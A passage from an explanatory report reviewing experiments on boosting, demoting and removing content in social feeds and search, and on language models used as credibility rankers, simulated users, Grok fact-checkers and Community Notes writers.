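Participants did not react much more often than before. Add News changed their total number of likes, comments, shares and other actions by −0.08 a day, compared with an average of about six. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.38 to 0.21, so an increase of about one action every five days is still possible. Frequent arguments provoked by the news should have raised this total, but a few extra hostile comments could easily go unnoticed in a count that includes likes.

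Like other small tests, Add News brought each post too few extra viewers to attract a crowd of opponents, so it could not show how large-scale promotion affects a comment section. The researchers may already have data that could settle part of the question. They recorded 196 million items that users saw and 1.2 million posts and comments that users wrote, so they could count how many comments disputing the news each group saw. They plan to publish results on the toxicity of posts that people saw and wrote, but these won't measure counter-content, because a polite false claim isn't toxic.

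### Reordering the comments as well

Two of the other feeds reordered comments as well as posts, using Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. The first, "Uprank Bridging", averaged each item's scores for six qualities: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", also subtracted points for qualities such as fearmongering, stereotyping, insults and threats. On average, items moved by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

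These feeds judged comments by their wording rather than by who approved of them. A third feed, Diverse Approval, was closer to the method behind Community Notes. It used a language model to judge whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, then replaced political posts with ones that passed. It left comments unchanged. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradicted political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.

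| Feed | Reordered comments | Polarization | User experience | Change in actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | No | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.08 |
| Uprank Bridging | Yes | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.05 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Yes | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | No | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.64* |
| Diverse Approval | No | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.55* |

Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

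Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization about as much as Add News did, without significantly worsening people's experience. It also raised trust in other people by about 0.1 standard deviations, according to the paper's table of separate feeds. Ranking hostile material lower may have helped, since Uprank Bridging alone had no significant effect, but the difference between the two feeds was not statistically significant either. Because both feeds reordered posts and comments together, we can't tell how much of the change came from the comments.

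A score based on tone can also rank a false comment above an accurate one. Suppose a mother writes kindly about her child's illness and falsely blames a vaccine. In this invented example, her comment might score 0.9 for personal story, 0.6 each for compassion, respect and curiosity, and 0.3 each for reasoning and affinity, an average of 0.55. A rude but accurate correction might score 0.6 for reasoning and 0 for the other five qualities, an average of 0.10. If it also scores 0.8 for both insult and toxicity, which each have a weight of −1/8, its total falls to −0.10. The problem is realistic, since very few of the anti-vaccine replies in the Twitter study described earlier were highly toxic. Reordering by tone could make a comment section calmer without reducing the number of false claims people read there.

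Challenging Stereotypes increased participants' actions by about 11%, which would count as success in an engagement-ranked feed, but these participants also reported a worse experience. Some of the extra activity may have been arguments, but the total doesn't separate arguments from other activity.

An earlier experiment did look at replies separately. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts hostile to political opponents or to democratic norms lower in some X users' feeds and, in a separate experiment, put more of these posts into other users' feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study, which included three days without changes. In the first experiment, exposure to these posts fell by 91%, and users' feelings about the other party warmed by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree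 scale. In the second, exposure rose by 23%, and feelings cooled by 2.48 degrees.

Neither change significantly affected how many replies participants wrote. This gives little support to the idea that a more hostile feed quickly makes people more argumentative, but the study could have missed a fairly large effect. In the second experiment, the resharing rate was 1.07% with the extra hostile posts and 0.52% without them, and even that doubling was not statistically significant. The study also did not count what other people wrote under the posts participants saw.

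### Teaching YouTube to recommend news

Changing a person's viewing history can also promote news. *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a browser extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes while the browser was open. YouTube added these videos to the user's history and adjusted its recommendations. The extension drew the videos from 39 reliable outlets and, like Add News, took half from centrist ones.

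The researchers recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. The extension recorded normal behaviour for a week, played the hidden videos for one group for two weeks, then went back to only recording for a final week. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of watching news, and a control group saw no change.

| Group with hidden news videos | Before | While the videos played | Week after |
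|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

These users watched about one more news video than the control group on each day they used YouTube, and still watched 0.25 more in the final week. The banner had no significant effect. Recommendations stayed high after the hidden videos stopped. The final week fell around Christmas and New Year for most participants, which may explain why viewing dropped even though recommendations did not. The sleep-reminder boost on the Chinese video platform also had lasting effects.

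The engagement system stayed on throughout, and the researchers in effect gave it false evidence that the user liked news. A platform could get a similar result by favouring news directly. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used this experiment to check whether simulated users responded in the same direction as real ones.

Unlike most studies of promotion, this one also looked for a rise in extreme content elsewhere on the platform. The extra news did not significantly change how much people watched radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, and it had no effect on viewing of political videos from non-news channels. Over the two weeks, it seems that users did not react to more mainstream news by seeking out its opponents on a noticeable scale, and neither did YouTube's recommendations treat an interest in news as an interest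 in conspiracy theories on such a scale.

Yu and colleagues reported what people watched and what they believed afterwards, but not what they saw in the comments. If someone watched an accurate report about vaccines and then read 20 comments calling it a lie, the measure of problematic channels would record no exposure. People's beliefs did not change, nor did their ability to tell true claims from false ones, so the experiment found neither a backfire nor a benefit to beliefs from the extra news.

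### Promotion and demotion in search results

The search engine DuckDuckGo and outside researchers ran an experiment comparing promotion with demotion. The experiment covered more than 463,000 pages of search results about Russia and Ukraine, in six languages and ten countries. All contained links to Russian state-affiliated outlets with a record of publishing false information. The experiment randomly left each page unchanged or applied one of nine changes.

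DuckDuckGo added a row of links to relevant news stories near the top of some pages. Clicks on news rose by 40%, though the researchers estimated some of these clicks because a fault left them unrecorded for the first four weeks. Clicks on the state-affiliated outlets did not fall significantly.

On other pages, DuckDuckGo moved the state-affiliated outlets down the list. Moving them down an average of eight places cut the share of pages on which people clicked one of these outlets from 5.84% to 2.90%. Moving them down six places cut it by nearly 30%. People were no more likely than before to leave the results page without clicking anything.

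DuckDuckGo also tried panels with text from Wikipedia and a link to the article. Some panels stated that Russia had invaded Ukraine, and others warned that Russian media censored their reporting. People clicked the links less than 0.3% of the time, and clicks on the state-affiliated outlets did not fall significantly.

The news links evidently attracted extra clicks without drawing many people away from the false sources. So adding reliable content to a page doesn't necessarily reduce exposure to false content on the same page. This is another reason to check what a boost displaces in a feed.

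None of the changes significantly increased clicks on the state-affiliated outlets, so there was no sign that warnings or competing news made them more tempting. The experiment could detect curiosity or defiance in individual searchers, but not the kind of exposure backfire that depends on replies, because a page of search results has no comment section and nobody gains a larger audience by attacking a link on it.

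### Removing posts from untrustworthy sources

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on several experiments during the 2020 US election. One of them, reported in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. This reduced exposure to these sources in the feed by about 70% on both platforms, but had no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes, even among people who had previously seen many such posts.

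Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, discusses the experiment in an article for the University of Technology Sydney. Nearly 16,000 volunteers took part, and half of them had posts from untrustworthy sources removed for three months. The median Facebook user got only 1.1% of their content from such sources, so the experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook participant saw each day. Removing so few posts would be unlikely to change most people's beliefs, even if false posts are persuasive.

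According to Rizoiu, 23% of Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of the content from untrustworthy sources. The lack of any change among heavy viewers of this content is therefore more informative than the average across all users, although the estimates for heavy viewers are less precise.

The experiment did not add reliable content, so it didn't test whether promoting such content works. It does show that a large cut in exposure doesn't necessarily make people believe false claims more. Most participants had no obvious way to know what was missing, which made them less likely to resent the change or become more attached to the sources. A public ban would be more likely to provoke resentment.

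The 70% figure could miss false content that replaced the removed posts. A source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had flagged it at least twice, so an unflagged account that posted the same false claim would count as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading vaccine content had 46 times the total impact of flagged content. Much of that gap exists because more people saw the unflagged content, so feeds could still contain plenty of it after the removals.

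### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Another of the 2020 experiments compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one. Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists the study among the project's first papers, published in July 2023. People with the ranked feed saw less misinformation, which seemed to suggest that Facebook's algorithm helped limit it.

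But, as Bagchi and colleagues objected, Facebook's emergency measures had altered the ranked feed. Rizoiu counts 63 measures from around the beginning of November 2020 and cites a re-analysis estimate that they cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. Measures that worked through ranking would have changed the ranked feed but not the order of posts in a chronological feed.

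This could reverse the result. In an invented example, 5.0% of posts in the normal ranked feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 4.5% in the chronological feed. The emergency measures then reduce the ranked feed's share by 24%:

| Period | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the emergency measures | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| During the emergency measures | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Average of two equal periods | 4.4% | 4.5% |

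Averaged over the whole experiment, the ranked feed looks slightly better, although its normal version is worse. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the two groups of people comparable but doesn't make an emergency feed representative of a normal one. The comparison is still valid for the feeds people had in those months. The objection applies to conclusions about Facebook's algorithm at other times.

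The emergency measures matter less for the removal experiment. They would have lowered the share of untrustworthy posts in its control group's feed, leaving the researchers fewer to remove. If the normal share was 5.0%, a 70% cut would remove 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 after the emergency measures. That makes the experiment a weaker test, but the difference is probably too small to explain why beliefs did not change at all.

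The dispute also affects how to read other tests of boosts. If a platform promotes health agencies and demotes false posts in the same week, a fall in opposing content may come entirely from the demotion. A fair test would keep the demotion the same for everyone and vary only the boost.

### Whether these experiments could have found a backfire

The experiments changed different parts of the feed, and their measurements limit what kind of backfire each could have found.

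| Experiment | What changed | Engagement scoring | Comments | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 (Los Angeles Times) | Trustworthiness decided which vaccine posts people saw | Off for choosing vaccine posts | Not in the reported figures | Debunked content −12%, health authorities +8% |
| Add News (Stray and colleagues) | News filled up to 15% of the feed | On | No count of comments opposing the news | Slightly less polarization, worse experience |
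| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (Stray and colleagues) | Tone decided the order of posts and comments | Supplied the posts, but not their final order | New order, but no count of opposing comments | Slightly less polarization |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down or up | On for other posts | Count of participants' own replies | No significant change in replies |
| Yu and colleagues | Hidden news videos changed viewing histories | On | Not in the reported results | More news viewing, no significant change for conspiratorial channels |
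| DuckDuckGo | News links added, or false sources moved down | Search ranking | None on the page | More news clicks, or about half as many clicks on false sources |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Posts from untrustworthy sources removed | On | Main results cover feed exposure and attitudes | Exposure −70%, no measurable change in beliefs |

None of these experiments randomly boosted authoritative posts and then measured opposing content in the replies. Donati and Song came close in their study of racial justice posts, but they randomised which existing comments people saw, not how widely a post was shown. In 48 quasi-experiments, Wertz, Babinska and colleagues (2026) used Instagram ads to bring verified information to people who avoid the news, but they aimed to improve beliefs, attitudes and intentions, not to study replies.

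The missing test would have to randomise posts instead of users, since both groups of users would see any extra comments. A platform could take posts that health agencies were already going to publish and boost a random half of them. It could then compare how many opposing comments the boosted and unboosted posts received, and how often people saw those comments. It could also compare hostile quote posts and any attacks that followed on other pages.

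The platform would need about 390 posts with the boost and 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point increase in the share of opposing comments, at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that the share varies between posts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Several health agencies could supply that many posts in a few months.

The platform should run the test once with its normal engagement score and once with a score that ignores replies. If boosted posts drew the same share of opposing comments both times but reached far more people under the normal score, the ranker would be causing the extra reach. If reach was similar too, opponents would be coming because the posts had a large audience, and changing the ranking score would do little to stop them.

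## AI models as rankers, simulated users and sources of answers

A language model can classify a reply as friendly or hostile and estimate whether a post is credible, which an engagement score cannot do. A platform could use both judgements in ranking. Researchers also use language models to simulate users when testing a feed, and many people now ask a model questions instead of scrolling through posts.

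### Telling supporters from opponents

In early 2026, two posts about transgender people each spread through more than 2,200 accounts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to infer each reposter's view of transgender people from their profile and recent posts. The model labelled 97.8% of the first post's reposters as hostile, compared with 0.9% of the second's, and labelled 54.8% of the second's as supportive. The two posts look about equally popular by repost count, but Huang thinks the second, which used violent imagery, spread partly because people were condemning it.

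Finding hateful posts was harder than classifying the people who shared them. A larger model, GPT-4o, correctly classified 97.7% of 133 posts but missed two of the three that Huang judged hateful. Its accuracy was high because nearly all the posts were harmless. It wrongly flagged only one post as hateful, a satirical post that mocked anti-Muslim prejudice.

### Re-ranking by credibility

Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, start from the order a platform has already chosen and move credible posts up without disturbing that order too much. Their method picks the order with the highest value of

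Σₚ λᵖ · cₚ − α · D

Here cₚ is the credibility of the post at position p, from 0 to 1, and λᵖ is the chance that the user scrolls that far. D is the total number of places the posts have moved, and α is the penalty for each place. An order is Pareto optimal if no other order does better on one of the two aims without doing worse on the other.

In an invented feed of three posts, the platform puts a doubtful post first (credibility 0.2), a health agency's post second (0.9) and a newspaper's post third (0.6). With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.04, the most relevant orders compare as follows:

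| Order | Credibility seen | Places moved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, agency, newspaper | 1.043 | 0 | 1.043 |
| Agency, doubtful, newspaper | 1.155 | 2 | 1.075 |
| Agency, newspaper, doubtful | 1.206 | 4 | 1.046 |

The method chooses the second order. It would choose the third if α were below about 0.026, and leave the feed unchanged if α were above 0.056.

The method needs only the platform's order, not its scores, so a browser extension could apply it. Bayiz and colleagues found that its results stayed within 7% of the best trade-off possible with the scores. But the engagement score still determines which posts enter the feed and where each one starts. If hostile replies lift a false post from tenth place to first, the re-ranker incurs a penalty of α for each place it moves the post back down. The method doesn't re-rank comments, so an agency's post would move up with the hundreds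 of hostile replies under it. Bayiz and colleagues tested the method on old posts sorted by likes, without live users, so the test can't show how readers or opponents would respond.

The credibility scores combine Community Notes data with a language model's judgment. Each rating of a note counts as a vote on the post. If the note calls the post misleading, a "helpful" rating is a vote against the post and an "unhelpful" rating is a vote for it. The model compares the post with news articles and adds ten votes.

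Suppose someone proposes a note calling a health agency's accurate post misleading, and 60 raters find the note helpful while 40 do not. If the model judges the post accurate, the post's credibility is (40 + 10) / (100 + 10) = 0.45. Community Notes would probably not display that note if the 60 raters usually agreed with each other. The credibility formula omits this safeguard, so organised opponents could lower the credibility of an agency's posts by voting together.

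### Where a credibility ranker fails

Bayiz and colleagues tested several models on 1,165 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best result was an F1 score of 79%, from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with news articles added for recent claims. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were misleading with the share of misleading claims that the model flagged. Newer models would probably do better.

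About half of the test claims were misleading, and a real feed would usually contain a much smaller share. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are false, and a classifier catches 80% of the false posts but wrongly flags 20% of the accurate ones. It flags 40 false posts and 190 accurate ones, so 83% of the posts it pushes down are accurate.

News articles improved GPT-4o's verdicts only when they dated from around the time of the claim. The news archive began in January 2024, so for earlier claims the model received articles published after the claim, and it did worse than with no articles. The hardest case for such a classifier may therefore be a rumour in its first hours, before reporters have written about it, even though acting then would prevent the most exposure.

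An overall score can also hide political bias. A classifier could wrongly flag 10% of one party's accurate posts and 30% of the other's and still have a respectable average score. Bayiz and colleagues break their results down by year and by how strictly they define a misleading claim, but not by party. A platform that ranks by credibility should publish how often it wrongly flags accurate posts from each party.

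Authors will also learn what the classifier rewards. X already has a system that writes text to score well, though for a legitimate purpose. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* an AI writer that drafts up to three notes with each of two models. It keeps each model's best draft, as scored by another model, discards drafts that raters seem likely to reject, and deletes published proposals that start to do badly.

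Human raters still decide whether X displays these notes. If a classifier alone decided which posts were credible, a campaign group could use the same loop on false claims, generating fifty versions of a post and publishing the highest-scoring one. X has released the writer's code and prompts, which lets outsiders inspect the system but also helps anyone who wants to copy it.

### Trial runs with simulated users

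*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, released in November 2026, found that moving news to the top of a feed had a very large effect. GPT-4o-mini simulated 13,835 users, each with an age, a gender and a level of education. At each of 20 steps, a user received 40 real posts from X and could like, comment on or repost them, or follow their authors.

| Change to the feed | News as a share of users' actions |
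|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added at random positions | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added at random positions | 12.0% |
| Two news posts added under celebrities' names | 15.0% |
| Two news posts added in first and third place | 40.8% |

Position probably explains most of the last result. In unchanged feeds, 70% of actions went to the first three posts, and the top post did equally well whether or not it was news. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed. But they scroll through it, while the model processes all 40 posts as one long text. The researchers warn that this difference may exaggerate the effect.

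The outcome also counts a comment calling the news a lie the same as one praising it. The simulated users had no assigned politics, and their feeds did not respond to engagement, so the simulation can't show whether promoting news attracts opponents.

The researchers checked part of their simulation against the YouTube experiment that played hidden news videos. In that experiment, news's share of what real users watched rose by 1.36 percentage points for each point of news added to recommendations. In the simulation, each added point raised news's share of actions by 1.33 points with two posts and 1.11 with four. The results match closely, although watching a video is different from liking a post. The researchers know of no comparable human study of moving news to the top.

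In Huang's June 2026 simulation, adding warnings made some hateful posts spread further. GPT-4o-mini estimated the chance that each simulated user would repost a hateful post, and the program then used that chance to draw the outcome at random. Huang tested 15 variants of the warning, combining five wordings with three positions. The first anti-transgender post spread further with all of them, by 45% on average. The spread of an anti-Muslim post changed by less than 2%, and that of a post against diversity programmes rose by about 5% at most. A harmless entertainment post usually spread less with a warning.

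The large increase may have come from the model's instructions, under which hostile users repost inflammatory material 70–95% of the time. The anti-transgender post used coded language, so a warning that it might be hateful could have led the model to apply that rule. Huang thinks reposts of the anti-Muslim post barely changed because most users likely to repost it were already doing so.

The increase was also small in absolute terms. Posts in the simulation spread only along follower links, so the anti-transgender post could reach only about 182 accounts, and growth of 45% means it reached fewer than 60 more accounts. Huang connects the result to the implied truth effect, but that effect concerns posts without labels and doesn't explain why a labelled post would spread. Huang compared the simulated spread with real reposts but did not check the effect of warnings against human data. In estimates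 from real users on X, by contrast, notes reduced reposts.

In a third simulation, some well-meant changes made some problems worse. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated 500 Americans who could post, repost and follow. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and approaches 1 when one person has nearly all of them, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But strongly partisan users gained influence relative to others. Favouring posts with empathetic or well-reasoned language reduced the partisans' advantage but concentrated attention slightly. Showing people more posts from the other party made little difference.

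The partisans' advantage was weak to begin with. The correlation between partisanship and follower count averaged 0.11 across five runs, with a range of 0.01 to 0.14. Larooij and Törnberg checked that their simulation reproduced broad patterns of real platforms, such as clusters of like-minded users, and that two other language models gave similar patterns. They did not check the effects of their six changes against human experiments.

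Their users also couldn't reply to each other, so no pile-on could form. A useful simulation of boosting authoritative content would need users who distrust the source, visible replies and a ranker that learns from them. It should first reproduce a known human result, such as the higher rate of conservative comments that Donati and Song found in Republican areas.

### Grok's answers in threads

X users can tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, in a reply and ask whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

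Grok answers quickly, but few people see its answers. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 in *Asking Grok*. Grok's median response time was 2.68 minutes, although users who wanted a post checked typically asked about six hours after it appeared. When a post eventually received a helpful Community Note, the note took a median of 21 hours. The median Grok answer had 44 impressions.

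Asking Grok about a post could spread the post further than Grok's answer. The request is a reply, which can raise the post's score. The middle value in the earlier invented example was 50 further impressions per reply. At that rate, one request would add more views to the post than the median answer receives. X could prevent this by leaving requests to Grok out of its reply prediction. Bobek and colleagues did not test whether requests affect ranking.

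Agreement with fact-checkers is an imperfect measure of Grok's accuracy. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a test in which the verdicts of Grok 3, a 2025 model, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) does describe clear errors, in Grok's answers about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. The video had more than 6.8 million views.

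People also ask Grok about many accurate posts. Wack and Warren looked at 19,042 posts from early 2026 on which Grok gave a clear verdict, and found that it judged 51.4% of them true. In a smaller sample, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts. A "true" verdict could help a health agency whose accurate post has attracted hostile replies. But only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, so someone who distrusted Grok often had nothing to check.

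### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes can't confirm an accurate post, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors write confirming notes anyway, and Wack and Warren's sample includes 2,981 of them. X stopped assigning ratings to such notes in March 2022, after raters often said that the post didn't need a note. It later resumed rating them but still doesn't display them. An agency under attack therefore can't get a note displayed that confirms its post, while its critics can request one that calls the post misleading.

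AI writers have greatly increased the supply of notes on misleading posts. X began allowing them in September 2025, and a year later the number of notes displayed each day had risen by 86%. In June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, the largest AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X displayed while using 22% of raters' votes. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it proposed its note first 60% of the time.

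Proposing notes earlier could matter a great deal, since late notes barely reduce a post's total reposts. But writing notes faster removes only part of the delay, because a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X displays it.

AI notes won't remove the selection effect either. X gives AI writers posts that users have flagged, including by asking Grok whether they are true. The writers then prioritize posts likely to get a successful note, which depends partly on enough people seeing them. So posts with AI notes will still tend to be more popular than posts without them.

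Raters seem to prefer AI notes to human ones, though how much depends on their politics. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, submitted 1,614 AI-written notes over three months and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. The difference could reflect political bias in the notes, the choice of sources, or distrust of notes marked as AI-written. The ratings measure how helpful people found the notes, so they don't show which notes were more accurate.

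X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute part of this gap to timing, because AI writers had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and later notes collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

### Answers without public replies

A chatbot, or an AI summary above search results, answers each user privately, so opponents can't post replies underneath. The answer can still use comments they posted elsewhere as sources. Google's AI Overviews often use anonymous forum comments as evidence, according to earlier research cited in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that many of the AI-generated pages Perplexity cited on health and politics were on Reddit. Someone who reads a forum comment on the original page can see the replies disputing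 it, but a summary may leave them out.

Most of the cited sources are more reputable. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026), established institutions supplied more than 75% of the sources in ChatGPT's answers to randomly selected health questions. For questions about politicians in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), sites with medium or low credibility supplied 11.4% of sources in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Google's Gemini, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search results. Only about half of the sources had credibility ratings, so the small difference between AI Overviews and ordinary search may not mean much.

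These studies count the sources an answer cites, not the claims it repeats. An answer can cite the WHO and still repeat an opposing claim from elsewhere. It can also create false balance by giving a well-supported finding and a fringe objection one paragraph each, which makes them look equally strong. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that assistants rely heavily on fact-checking sources, which usually repeat a false claim to correct it. The experiments by Ecker and colleagues suggest that repeating the claim rarely does harm if the correction is clear.

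Nobody seems to have tested whether telling an AI assistant to prefer official sources reduces opposing claims or false balance in its answers. Researchers could ask the same questions with and without that instruction, then record how often the answers include an opposing claim, whether they rebut it and where it came from.

Some feed mechanisms carry over to private answers and others do not:

| In a ranked feed | In a private answer |
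|---|---|
| Opponents comment under a promoted post | No comment section, but the system may retrieve comments from other sites |
| Hostile replies raise a post's score | No direct equivalent, unless developers train the system to prolong conversations |
| A note arrives after most people have seen the post | The correction can arrive with the claim |
| A rebuttal introduces a claim to new people | The same can happen if the answer lists myths the user didn't ask about |
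| A headline used as a search term leads to poor sources | The same can happen if the system searches with the user's wording |
| Creators learn which posts gain reach | Authors can write pages for the system to cite |

The last of these has already begun. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* notes that health organisations are investing in ways to become more visible in systems like ChatGPT. Others have tried to flood AI systems with false content. Grok combines both sets of risks when it uses material from the web to answer in a public thread.

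### Steering systems that rank or answer

Telling an assistant to prefer official sources is much like adding a boost to an engagement score. If the search step still favours popular pages, the assistant receives the same comment threads along with an instruction to discount them. Developers could instead have the search step select passages by how well their evidence supports an answer. Any new objective needs testing too, since a gate that rewards replies, for example, can reward pile-ons.

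Platforms and developers also need to count exposure in replies, quote posts and copies on other sites. A language model can help with this even if it makes mistakes. Let h be the share of hostile replies that it flags and f the share of other replies that it flags by mistake. Then

True hostile share = (flagged share − f) / (h − f)

If the model flags 20% of replies, with h = 80% and f = 10%, the true share is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. To estimate h and f, people would have to label a sample by hand, separately for boosted and unboosted posts in case the error rates differ. The correction works for totals but can't identify which replies the model misjudged, so a classifier that is good enough to measure a boost's effects may still be too unreliable to decide whose reply to hide.

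Platforms should test changes in stages, starting with simulations, which are inexpensive and can rule out weak designs and reveal unexpected failures. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated users on data from X and the Chinese platform Weibo, then adjusts the feed's rules based on their responses. Rules tuned this way may exploit quirks of the model, so a platform should next run a small randomised test with people. It could then boost a random set of posts to measure replies, and finally introduce the change country by country to see whether critics start writing more.

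Users should also be able to find out who decides what is authoritative or misleading. PolitiFact rates claims on six levels, and Bayiz and colleagues counted the lowest three as misleading, a total of 600 of their 1,165 claims. Including the fourth level, "Half True", would have added 200 claims, for a total of 800. Every model they tested matched PolitiFact best at that stricter setting. Because the cutoff can change how so many claims are classified, a platform that ranks by credibility should publish it, along with its list of trusted sources and a way to appeal.

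Community Notes publishes its code and data. AI models can write notes on it, but only people rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed.

### When the authority is wrong

The strongest reason for caution is that authorities make mistakes. If someone had pointed out the risk from the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia before its manufacturer did, a classifier that compared posts with official statements might have ranked the warning as misinformation. Public replies at least let a doctor or a patient point out such a mistake to the authority's audience.

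People can't see an AI assistant's private answers to others or post corrections under them, as they can with posts in a public feed. If the assistant strongly prefers official sources, it may also repeat their errors to everyone who asks.

Developers can preserve some of the check without giving every objection equal space. An assistant could say which agency made a recommendation and when, and include well-supported criticism. Outsiders could propose notes on common answers, and raters who usually disagree with each other could decide which notes to display. Developers could also ask the assistant a fixed set of health questions every week and publish the answers, so that anyone could see how long it kept repeating advice after an agency had withdrawn it.
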